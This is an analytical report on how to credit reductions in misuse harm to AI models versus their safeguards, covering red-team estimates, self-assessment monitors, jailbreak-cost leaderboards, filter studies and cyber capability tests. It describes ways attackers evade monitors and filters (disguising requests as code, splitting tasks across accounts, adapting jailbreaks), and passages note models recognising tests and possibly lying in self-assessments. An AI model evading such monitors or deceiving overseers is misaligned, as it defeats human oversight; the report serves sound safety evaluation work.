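| Damage from a successful attempt | Outside world | Expert judgement |

The red-team curves are probably the best-supported input, although the developer has to extrapolate them and show that the testers are at least as capable as real novices. The number of attempts, how long people persist and the damage they could do are much less well supported, because large-scale attacks are rare and these inputs can't be tested by experiment. An error in the number of attempts or in the damage changes the result proportionally. An error in persistence can have an even larger effect. If 10% of the novices in the example, rather than 5%, persisted for 30 weeks, two attempts would succeed, and the harm added by the assistant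 would triple from 0.5 to 1.5 with no change in the model or the safeguards.

The estimate also assumes that attempts are independent, that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, and that people make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. The paper describes these as assumptions "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". Conservative assumptions are a reasonable way to show that harm is below a threshold, but they work badly for assigning credit. A cautious developer might assume 100 attempts a year when there are ten. The estimate of remaining harm would then be too high, which is safe, but the estimate of harm prevented would also be too high, at seven successful attempts instead of 0.7.

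The reduction from eight to one also combines the effects of the model and its deployment. The unprotected assistant in the comparison was trained to answer every request, so the reduction includes the effect of refusal training as well as classifiers and bans. Separating these effects would require another red-team test, with refusal training but no classifiers. The effect of bans is easier to isolate because the developer has measured how much time they add. If bans account for 15 of the 20 added weeks, an attempt would take 15 weeks without them. If 30% of novices persist that long, six attempts would succeed instead of one.

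The hypothetical developer also monitors the deployment after launch. It keeps the red team working, adds newly found jailbreaks to the training data of the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours, and promises to correct the deployment within a month if the estimate approaches the threshold. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless, but risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a month is fast enough. That result depends on attempts being slow. The paper leaves open what to do about harms that need only a few requests, against which a two-day ban would also be of little use.

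### A model that reviews its own conversations

The monitor in these examples is separate from the model, but Anthropic also uses the model itself as a monitor. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's responses, the software adds a short instruction asking Claude for a safety assessment of the conversation. The assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and it includes a one-sentence reason. It takes little extra computation because the processed conversation is still in memory. The assessment adds less than 2% to the computation and users don't see it, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

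On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, which will have made mistakes. They also don't measure the share of harmful answers that the monitor detects, because the flagged conversations can include harmful requests that Claude refused. Flagging a refused request is still useful when it identifies a person who may succeed later.

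A false-positive rate of 1% can create a lot of review work. If 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, the monitor flags 780 of them along with 9,990 harmless ones. Only about 7% of its flags are then correct, so the operator can't reasonably ban every flagged account. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic groups the flags by organisation each day and sends accounts with several high-risk flags to its safety staff. This removes many chance errors, though a legitimate security tester might trigger the same false flag every day. Anthropic can name approved work in the instruction so that Claude doesn't flag it.

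The 78% figure can't be converted into a share of misusers caught without data on how misses cluster by account. If the monitor misses 22% of harmful conversations independently, it will miss all three of a misuser's conversations only about 1% of the time (0.22³), so repeated misuse makes detection easier. But if the misuser relies on one disguise that gets past the monitor every time, repetition doesn't help.

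A model may flag a conversation as harmful after helping with it, because recognising harm and refusing to help are separate dispositions. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a post on tests of earlier models, found that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the requests that it correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Asking the model separately whether a conversation is harmful can therefore make use of knowledge that did not affect its first answer.

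*Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) objects that a jailbreak that gets the model to help may also get it to assess the conversation as harmless. A small external classifier interprets the conversation less well, but the jailbreak has not already worked on it. Such correlated failures could make the 78% detection rate misleading. Suppose Claude answers 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, and self-assessment misses 220 of the 1,000. If 80 of those misses are among the 100 that Claude answered, the monitor has caught 78% of the requests but only 20% of the harmful answers.

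Some evidence suggests that self-assessment is weak against determined attackers. When Anthropic tested it as a real-time blocker, attack success fell only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网. That gives b = 1 − 54/79, or about 0.32. The reduction was small partly because attackers can see which message was blocked, revise it and try again. Anthropic runs the assessment in the background, where attackers get no such signal, but users keep the answers they receive before staff act. Self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, so it doesn't always fail in the same cases as they do.

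Credit for any resulting fall in harm is hard to divide. Anthropic trained Claude to write these assessments, and a copy of the weights would include that skill but not the instruction, the daily grouping, the reviewers or the bans. Somebody who copied the weights and never asked for an assessment would get no reduction in harm from the skill, so the copying test credits the deployment. The removal test gives full credit to both the model and the deployment, as it did for a monitor and the staff who ban accounts. A Shapley split would give each half.

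In an estimate of expected harm, the effect is simplest to count under n, the number of risky requests, as with any other monitor that leads to bans. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic applied the supervised stage of training only to the text of the assessment, not to the conversation before it. This should leave q largely unchanged, which supports counting the effect under n. But the estimate should name the model that wrote the assessments, because a different one could perform very differently.

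凤凰网 reports a test of four model sizes in which the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both with a false-positive rate of 1%. (The second figure is higher than Fable 5's 78%, so the tests were presumably different.) If, pessimistically, these rates are also the shares of the 50 misusers that each model catches after two days, and nobody returns, the 50 would get 312 harmful answers in 30 days with the largest model as monitor and 2,552 with the smallest. An operator who moved to a cheaper model could therefore lose most of the benefit of monitoring, even with the same instruction, reviewers and ban policy.

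Other monitors can lose value as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning then has less evidence, even if the monitor's software hasn't changed. Anthropic warned in its May 2025 report on safeguards that their overall effectiveness may shift as attackers and defenders adapt to each other.

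Self-assessment has a further problem when the model itself is suspected of wrongdoing. 凤凰网 reports that self-assessment has flagged cases in which Claude acted without a user's authorisation, but that a model capable of deceiving users could also lie in its assessment. A low rate of self-reported misconduct could mean that the model behaves well or that it conceals what it does. An estimate would rely on the model's honesty twice if it treated the low rate as evidence of a good disposition and also credited self-monitoring with catching the remaining misconduct.

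### Misuse spread over conversations and accounts

Some misuse is hard to detect because no single conversation contains much evidence of it. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) examines attackers who split a harmful task into parts that look harmless separately. Models that refused nearly all the complete requests still helped with many of the parts. Before further training, a detector that assessed one request at a time did little better than chance on these parts. A detector that assessed a user's most suspicious requests together did better, but still gave many false alarms when most of the user's history was harmless.

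A patient misuser can split a harmful task across conversations that each look harmless, so a per-conversation test supports only limited credit for the model or the monitor. A refusal rate of 99% on complete requests doesn't show that the model withholds 99% of the help such a misuser could get. The formula for expected harm would have to treat the whole campaign as the situation, and q as the chance that the model helps with enough of the parts. Likewise, a monitor's 78% detection rate for harmful conversations doesn't measure how often it would detect campaigns whose conversations each pass as harmless.

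Tracking users helps only if the operator can identify them, and Brown and colleagues assume that each user has a stable account. Suppose a monitor bans an account after four harmful answers. A misuser with one account gets four, but a misuser with ten accounts can get three on each, or 30 in all, without triggering a ban. Ten accounts also give the misuser ten times the daily rate limit of one account. If identity checks let the operator link the ten accounts, the monitor can ban this misuser after four answers too. Preventing the other 26 answers requires both the checks and the monitor, so neither safeguard's credit can be measured with the other switched off.

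An account can also represent many people. 凤凰网 reports that self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer of Anthropic's API, which businesses use to build their own products. Ending that customer's access could stop a lot of misuse at once. But if the customer is a business with its own users, a ban also cuts off honest users, and those misusing the model may move to another product built on it. The business may be the only party able to ban individuals.

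Monitoring across conversations also requires someone to keep a record of them. An operator that deletes conversations after 30 days, the retention period for Fable 5, can't compare this week's requests with those from two months ago. Anthropic doesn't retain the conversations of some business customers, so it can't make such comparisons for them at all. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a tool, in public beta since November 2026, that helps these customers detect misuse spread over many requests while the data stays in their own cloud storage. Because the customer then holds the evidence, the speed of any response and part of the credit for it depend on the customer as well as on Anthropic.

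## Published evaluations with safeguards on and off

Outsiders can't measure a service's monitors and bans, so they mostly rely on scores that developers and independent testers publish. A published score usually describes only the model with its safeguards removed, the model's behaviour on a set of test prompts, or the service as customers receive it. These can give very different numbers for the same weights. Service A's model, for example, answers 2% of risky requests harmfully, and the service's filter stops 90% of those answers. If the same model can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks when testers remove every safeguard, the developer could truthfully publish 60%, 2% or 0.2%.

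### What each kind of test estimates

A capability test looks for the most that a model can do. Testers normally search for the prompt, tools and method of choosing words that together score best. The result therefore approximates a maximum:

$$\text{capability}(m) \approx \max_{d \in D(m)} \text{score}(d)$$

Here D(m) is the set of systems that somebody could build on the model m. If a model solves 30% of a set of problems when it has to answer at once, 60% when it can reason first and 80% when it also has a calculator, its capability on those problems is at least 80%. The maximum may be higher, since testers try only a few systems and somebody may later build a better one. Filters and refusals lower the score on harmful tasks, so the best-scoring system will normally have neither, and capability testers have good reason to switch them off.

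A disposition test measures what a model tends to do in situations the testers choose. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines safety evaluations as measures of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm and of how severe that harm would be. In the formula for expected harm, these measures cover propensity (q) and severity (s) but leave out exposure (n) and the effect of filters and limits (b). Anthropic uses the results to decide, among other things, which safeguards to release with a model. Testing the model before choosing its safeguards is sensible, but a better score on such a test does not by itself show that the finished service is less harmful.

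Disposition scores are often averages, but an attacker can keep looking for prompts that work better than average. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. They varied each item in four ways and placed it in a simulated deployment. When they counted only a model's worst response to each item, safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points.

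The dashboard from Emmerson and colleagues also lets readers include capability in the score. With equal weights, the result is the square root of safety × (100 − capability). A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets about 57, the same as a model with scores of 40 and 20. The second model reaches that result mostly because it is less capable. With no weight on capability, Emmerson and colleagues describe the score as "pure model propensity for harm", which is accurate only if no provider's filter blocked any of the requests.

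The same answer can be more harmful to some users than to others. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, had a language model rate financial and health advice from three chatbots on a seven-point scale. The advice averaged about 5, or "safe", when the judge had no information about the user. When the judge also read a profile of a highly vulnerable user, the average for the same advice fell to about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". The numbers depend on the judge and its instructions, but a service for people in debt can have a higher s than its developer estimates from tests, even with the same weights and filters.

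A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that such recognition shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. For example, an audit might find misconduct in 1% of transcripts, all of it in the 57% where recognising a test didn't shape a substantive choice. If the other 43% would otherwise have shown misconduct at the same rate, the true rate is about 1.8%. It could be much higher if the model mostly recognised the scenarios in which it would otherwise have misbehaved.

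A test of the deployed service sends requests through the route customers use and counts the harmful results that get through. This comes closest to measuring residual harm but, as with Services A and B, the count alone doesn't separate q from b.

### Results before and after mitigation

Researchers at FAR.AI think developers should publish more than one of these results. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, call for tests both before and after a developer applies its safety measures. The post summarises their longer paper, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. They reviewed what companies had published about models that are now old:

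| Developer and model | Results before mitigation | Results after mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, for "low-refusal" versions | No |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, with little detail |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen-2.5 | No | Basic results only |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No | No |

Meta's entries are unclear because its public statement on chemical, biological and nuclear risks was one sentence and didn't identify the version tested. The table records early practice, and some developers now publish more. For instance, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 gave prompt-injection results with and without its probes.

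Bowen and colleagues define a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses nothing. A post-mitigation model may have refusal training, filters or both. In the earlier example of 1,000 harmful requests, the pre-mitigation model would give 900 harmful answers and the post-mitigation model would give 80. Readers could not tell from these results whether a copy of the trained weights, running without the filter, would give 200 harmful answers or 700. Finding out would take a third test, with the refusal training in place and the filter off.

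Their recommendation is better suited to its actual purpose of informing release decisions. If a model has dangerous capabilities but refuses reliably, they think restricted access through a developer's service may be acceptable but publishing the weights is unsafe. The pre-mitigation result matters most when deciding whether to publish the weights, because people can remove trained refusals from weights they have downloaded. If the model has no dangerous capabilities and refuses poorly, they think release may still be safe, but the developer should improve its safeguards before building a more capable model.

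A model evaluated under a label such as "without guardrails" may still have a working safeguard. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests this way, but the models still refused requests. Anthropic did not specify how often its "low-refusal" versions refused. If a model can complete 50% of a set of tasks but refuses 40% of them regardless of difficulty, it will score 30%, and readers may mistake its refusals for inability.

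Bowen and colleagues had no access to pre-mitigation models for their own case study, so they measured knowledge with multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger safety filters. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often the models complied. GPT-4o and o1 answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, and the other three with fewer than 15%. The method was a good way to show that o1 and GPT-4o had similar knowledge but very different behaviour, though it couldn't determine whether GPT-4o's compliance came from weak refusal training, weak filters or both.

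A result measured with safeguards on applies only to the kind of access the testers had. Google allowed customers to fine-tune Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro without restrictions on the training data, which made it easy to remove the models' safeguards. A low rate of harmful answers in ordinary chat would be weak evidence of what a customer could obtain after removing the safeguards.

### The price of a jailbreak

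In July 2026, FAR.AI started a public comparison of safeguards, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into components, built a toolkit to recombine them automatically, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. They defined a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemistry or cybersecurity. The score is the estimated cost of using the toolkit to find a universal jailbreak.

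An attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested cost $58 to develop, and one for cybersecurity alone cost $24. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, and estimates that finding one with the same method would cost more than $14,000.

This measure includes attacker effort, which a percentage of successful prompts often leaves out. But the prices assume a low-effort attacker, and for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, so the absence of a jailbreak below $14,000 is not evidence that no cheaper one exists.

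The leaderboard's scores describe deployments, although it ranks them as "models". FAR.AI counts refusal training, input and output filters, and monitors that read the model's reasoning as one set of safeguards. The $14,000 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore doesn't show how easily someone could misuse a copy of its weights. The price also doesn't measure how dangerous the answers are. Two services that each cost $58 to break can cause very different amounts of harm if one model has much more knowledge than the other.

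The leaderboard also complicates estimates of how much harm one service's safeguards prevent. FAR.AI expects attackers to try other models when one refuses them. Suppose a service with strong safeguards turns away 100 attackers, and 70 of them get equally useful help from a service with weaker safeguards. An estimate for the first service should count 100 prevented misuses, while an estimate of total harm should count only 30. The total reduction would be larger if the second service improved its safeguards.

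### The UK's test with cyber safeguards disabled

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports a capability test on a simulated company network, or cyber range, with stronger security than AISI's earlier ranges. The network's builders did not plant a way to break in, so the models had to find their own. Both Astra models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs.

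Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of capability on this network. If the true success rate were below about 78%, a perfect result would happen less than 5% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret, since a model can fail because it lacks the skill, its harness is poor, or its training left some reluctance that the testers did not remove. Lack of skill is the most likely explanation here, but a failed capability test never rules out the other two.

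AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards and states that the results don't reflect performance in public deployment. The test therefore can't show that an OpenAI customer could break into this network on every attempt, or that OpenAI's safeguards are weak. In the formula, AISI removed b to find out what the model could do, and the result bears mainly on s, the severity of the consequences if somebody gets past the safeguards.

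The network had no active defenders either. Defenders would work for the company under attack, so their absence is a separate limitation from OpenAI's safeguards being off. AISI had noted that its earlier ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for triggering alerts. A setup error also gave the models more starting access than intended. A real company with alert staff might therefore stop some attacks that succeeded here, even with the safeguards off. Someone estimating harm from a public service would have to account for both OpenAI's safeguards and the target's defences, and measure each separately.

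The settings are appropriate for questions about a threshold. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI's result is direct evidence on the second condition but weaker evidence on the first, because one simulated network can't stand in for many real systems. OpenAI had already said that its preliminary evaluations could not rule out the Critical level for Astra.

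A test without safeguards is also relevant to stolen weights and future open-weight models. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in its internal evaluations, and it later measured smaller gaps. It warned that these gaps don't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in cyber capability. If an open-weight model did match Astra, Astra's success rate without safeguards would be the starting point for estimating the harm.

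A capability test and a safeguard test can be combined by comparing costs. AISI reports a median cost of $168 for a GPT-6.2 Astra run. Suppose that getting past Astra's safeguards cost $14,000, the lower limit that FAR.AI estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol. For a single attack, the jailbreak would cost more than 80 times as much as the run, and the safeguards would deserve credit for deterring attackers with small budgets. But an attacker who reused a universal jailbreak 100 times would pay only $140 per attack for it, less than for the run itself. The safeguards would discourage a one-time attacker much more than an organised group planning many attacks, at least until the developer noticed the jailbreak and blocked it.

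### Jailbreaks against the model and its filters

Academic tests of jailbreaks have mostly attacked models without filters. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, argue that such tests may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice. They assembled 417 distinct harmful prompts and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic. They then tested attacks on services in which one filter checks the request and another checks the answer:

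$$\text{output} = \text{Filter}(\text{LLM}(\text{Filter}(P)))$$

By their definition, an attack with the prompt P succeeds only if it passes both checks and the answer is harmful. Their results for open-weight models cover nine attacks, five small models and six filters. The main score, however, is a "pass rate", the share of harmful prompts for which the filter flags neither the request nor the answer. It includes prompts that the model refused. The following results are for TAP, an attack in which a language model repeatedly refines its prompts, with OpenAI's moderation service as the filter:

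| Model | Attack success without filter | Pass rate | Harmful answers that could get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 31% | 39% | 0–31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 34% | 0–31% |
| Vicuna-7B | 88% | 34% | 22–34% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 28% | 26–28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 28% | 26–28% |

The last column follows from the other two. The share of harmful answers that get through can't exceed either the attack success rate or the pass rate. If those two rates add up to more than 100%, some prompts must count toward both. For Mistral-7B, at least 98 + 28 − 100 = 26% of the prompts do.

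Llama-2 has the highest pass rate in the table, but the pass rate doesn't measure residual harm, so this doesn't show that Llama-2 is the least safe. The filter flagged only 4% of its outputs, compared with 34% of Mistral's, probably because Llama-2 mostly refused and refusals contain nothing to flag. The results put b between 71% and 73% for Mistral-7B, but it could be anything from 0 to 100% for Llama-2. Finding b for Llama-2 would require knowing how many of the prompts that passed also got harmful answers.

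This gap in the data matters less when a filter catches nearly everything. With OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as the filter, pass rates for TAP were 1% or 2% on all five models, so at most 2% of the prompts can have produced harmful answers that reached the user, however the model responded.

Adding a filter can change which attack is the most dangerous, so a developer who tests only the model can end up working on the wrong attack first. On Mistral-7B, an attack called Adaptive succeeded 99% of the time without a filter, but OpenAI's moderation service let none of its prompts through. CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as programming tasks, succeeded only 42% of the time without a filter. The moderation service flagged 3% of CodeChameleon's requests and 36% of the answers, and 64% of the prompts passed both checks. Since 42% of the prompts had succeeded, at least 6% must have produced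 harmful answers that passed the filter.

Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack they tried can be detected by at least one filter, but an operator gets only the protection of the filters it installs. The filter GradSafe missed every CodeChameleon prompt on all five models, while o3 missed no more than 2%. The researchers also note that jailbreaks typically target the model's training and ignore filters. An attacker who knows about the filter will probably do better, as a new adversary did against the guard classifier in the earlier study by Alotaibi and Ahmed. Xin and colleagues add that filters could block fewer harmless requests.

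### What a report has to state

A reader can attribute a score to the model or to its deployment only if the report describes what the testers ran. At a minimum, it should state six things:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Weights | The exact model version, and whether its refusal training was intact |
| Prompt | The system prompt and any instructions added for the test |
| Filters | Which classifiers and monitors were active, what each could read, and what each blocked |
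| Tools | The harness, permissions and starting access |
| Access | Whether testers used the public service, a special version or the weights |
| Attacker effort | Skill, number of attempts, time or money, and whether the attacker adapted to the filters |

Crediting filters takes particular care when a business adds its own to a service that already has some. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) examined biology assistants with extra controllers placed after the provider's service. Two setups with Opus models passed a test of separating hazardous requests from legitimate ones. A later breakdown credited 55.3 points to the provider, −4.3 to one controller and 0.0 to the other. The paper calls the two passes "one provider phenomenon, not two downstream safeguard successes". Without the breakdown, each controller's developer could have advertised a pass. The provider's 55.3 points may combine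 the model's refusals with blocks by the provider's filters.

Benchmarks can record provider blocks separately from model refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which sent 200 prompts to each model, listed the blocks separately and, like the Ubicloud study, left them out of the model's refusal rate. Suppose the provider blocks 40 of 200 prompts and the model refuses 120 of the remaining 160. The model's refusal rate is 75% with the blocked prompts excluded, and the service's rate, which counts both blocks and refusals, is 80%. If the model had received all 200 prompts, its rate would have been between 60% and 80%, depending on how it responded to the 40 that were blocked. Readers can work this out if a report gives the numbers of prompts, blocks and refusals. MLCommons measures the difference directly by grading bare models and complete systems separately, but this requires access to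 the bare model.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes that developers and red teams often have unreleased "helpful-only" versions of a model, which attackers lack. Results from these versions help estimate the model's capability, but they overestimate what an outsider could get from the public service unless the outsider can get past its refusals and filters.

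The number of attempts can greatly change a result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model received each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without any special attack. By an informal manual check, about 42% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. If every request had the same chance of success, that chance would be only about 0.5% per attempt. The scoring rule mattered even more. A rule that counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success gave a 100% success rate, because it also counted incoherent answers.

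Automated judges can bias a result in the other direction. The judge used by Alotaibi and Ahmed declined to grade 240 of 8,003 responses. Counting those as failed attacks would have lowered measured attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for each safeguard and credited the safeguards for the judge's refusals. A report should therefore describe its scoring rule along with the six items in the table.

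For agents, the tools entry has to cover many components. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines an evaluation harness to include code, configuration, tools, permissions, prompts, task versions and graders. To credit one of these, testers can apply the removal test to it while keeping the rest as constant as possible.

Testers can also test a permission limit without waiting for the model to break a rule. In an example from *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating complete AI systems, testers send 60 refund requests above an agent's limit to a sandboxed payment gateway. This measures b directly but gives no information about q. Even if the gateway blocks all 60, its true failure rate could be as high as about 5%. In the example, approval to run the agent expires after 30 days, or sooner if the model, a tool or the authorisation service changes version.

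## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one model with two sets of safeguards

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to vetted organisations that defend important software, through the Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic states in the system card that the two have the same underlying weights. Fable 5 has additional classifiers to prevent misuse, and Mythos 5 runs with some of these safeguards lifted. The two products can therefore be used to compare different safeguards on the same model, which published results seldom allow.

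Anthropic also limits the expected harm from each product through a different term of the formula. Anyone may send Fable 5 a risky request, so Anthropic relies on classifiers to stop harmful answers (a high b). With Mythos 5, it relies more on choosing who may send requests (a low n). It planned to deploy Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

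### Fallback to Opus 4.8

Fable 5's new classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app tells the user. Businesses that use Fable 5 through the API get a refusal unless they opt in to this fallback.

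At launch, Anthropic reported that fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Most sessions are harmless, so this figure gives little information about the share of harmful requests that the classifiers catch. For a risky request sent through an app, the chance of a harmful answer is

$$h = (1-f)\,q_{\text{new}} + f\,q_{\text{Opus}}$$

where f is the share of risky requests that go to Opus 4.8, q_new is the chance that the new model answers an unflagged one harmfully, and q_Opus is the chance that Opus 4.8 answers a flagged one harmfully. The system card likewise describes Fable's overall propensity as "a mixture" of the two models' behaviour.

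Suppose an app receives 1,000 risky requests and the classifiers flag 950. If Opus 4.8 answers 4% of the flagged requests harmfully and the new model answers 10% of the other 50 harmfully, users get 38 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 5 from the new model. Most of the harmful answers then depend on how Anthropic trained Opus 4.8, although those answers would probably be less useful to an attacker than the new model's.

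### Cyber tests with blocking and with fallback

Anthropic's launch post reports that the classifiers prevented Fable 5 from making any progress on cyber tests. These tests used a mode that blocks flagged requests instead of sending them to Opus 4.8, and nobody tried to evade the classifiers.

The system card also reports results on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known browser flaws into working attacks. With safeguards off, the model gained the ability to run arbitrary code in more than half of the 41 test environments. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. Since the weights were the same, the classifiers should be credited with stopping those runs, at least against users who don't try to evade them.

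App users get the fallback, though, and then the reduction is only the gap between the two models:

| Test | New model, safeguards off | Opus 4.8 | Reduction if Opus 4.8 does every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for Firefox flaws | 88.4% | 8.8% | 90% |
| ExploitBench, average steps reached out of 16 | 10.75 | 5.56 | 48% |
| Serious flaws found in open-source software | 32.4% | 18.2% | 44% |
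| CyberGym, known flaws reproduced | 83.8% | 78.1% | 7% |

Falling back to Opus 4.8 would remove nine tenths of the working Firefox exploits but hardly any of the successes on CyberGym, where Opus 4.8 is nearly as good. In normal use Opus 4.8 also has cyber classifiers, so customers will probably get less from it than these scores suggest.

Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives attackers no advantage over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because the classifiers fire so consistently. This is an inference, since the system card reports no cyber scores for Fable 5 itself. Opus 4.8 might do better when it takes over a problem the stronger model has worked on for 27 turns than when it starts from the beginning. Running the tests in fallback mode would show whether attackers gain an advantage over using Opus 4.8 alone.

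In another internal test, an automated attacker tried to get several models to complete short offensive tasks, going back and trying again whenever a classifier blocked it. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5, each with its own safeguards. Anthropic had chosen tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually do. An attacker interested only in these tasks could use Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, so the 5% matters mainly as evidence about harder tasks that only the newer model can do. The fall from 57% to 5% also reflects changes in both the weights and the classifiers. To isolate the classifiers' effect, Anthropic would need to run the same attacker against Mythos 5.

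### The search for a universal jailbreak

Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders who get past the safeguards, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Most of those hours went into a public competition to attack Opus 4.8 behind similar classifiers. Participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on a single, fairly simple task. A private competition against Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. At the public competition's success rate, 2,000 submissions would produce 0.04 successes on average, so the private result can't show whether Fable 5 was harder or somewhat easier to break than Opus 4.8.

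Testing the classifiers on another model is reasonable if they provide nearly all the protection, as Cunningham and colleagues found for an earlier system. The substitution is imperfect because Anthropic had to train a separate probe for Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 may refuse a request that Fable 5 would answer. Participants also couldn't use the API to automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, as a real attacker might.

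The UK's AISI had more success against the final safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. In about two more days they extended it to agents, which sometimes carried out several malicious steps but did not reliably complete long tasks. AISI was still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model, and it cautioned that these times don't measure how robust Fable 5's safeguards are compared with others. The security firm Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting an older attack and then used it to get Opus 4.8, which had similar classifiers, to exploit a Firefox flaw.

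These results are compatible with the 407 flags in 410 runs, because b is lower against experts who have days to work than against someone who simply asks. Anthropic aims to make the remaining jailbreaks take enough time and resources that staff can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. It doesn't claim that the classifiers are unbreakable, so part of the protection has to come from monitoring.

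### Alignment measured on Mythos 5

Anthropic used the shared weights to support a different kind of claim. It ran its main alignment audit on Mythos 5, found a level of misaligned behaviour similar to that of Opus 4.8, and inferred that Fable 5's level would be similar because the underlying model is the same. Its case for Fable 5 therefore has two parts:

| | Alignment | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Product tested | Mythos 5 | Fable 5, or Opus 4.8 with similar classifiers |
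| Fable 5's extra classifiers | Off | On |
| Main reason Fable 5 should be safe | It has the same weights as Mythos 5 | Classifiers stop or reroute dangerous requests |

The inference about alignment is sound for requests that don't trigger the classifiers, and one direct comparison supports it. Anthropic sent both products a standard set of harmful requests covering 16 policy areas in seven languages, with no system prompt. Mythos 5 responded harmlessly to 97.09% and Fable 5 to 96.94%, a difference smaller than the margin of error. The new classifiers made no measurable difference, presumably because most of the policy areas fall outside the subjects they cover. Adding the system prompt from Anthropic's chat app had a much larger effect, raising Fable 5's rate to 98.51% and halving its harmful responses from about 3.1% to 1.5%.

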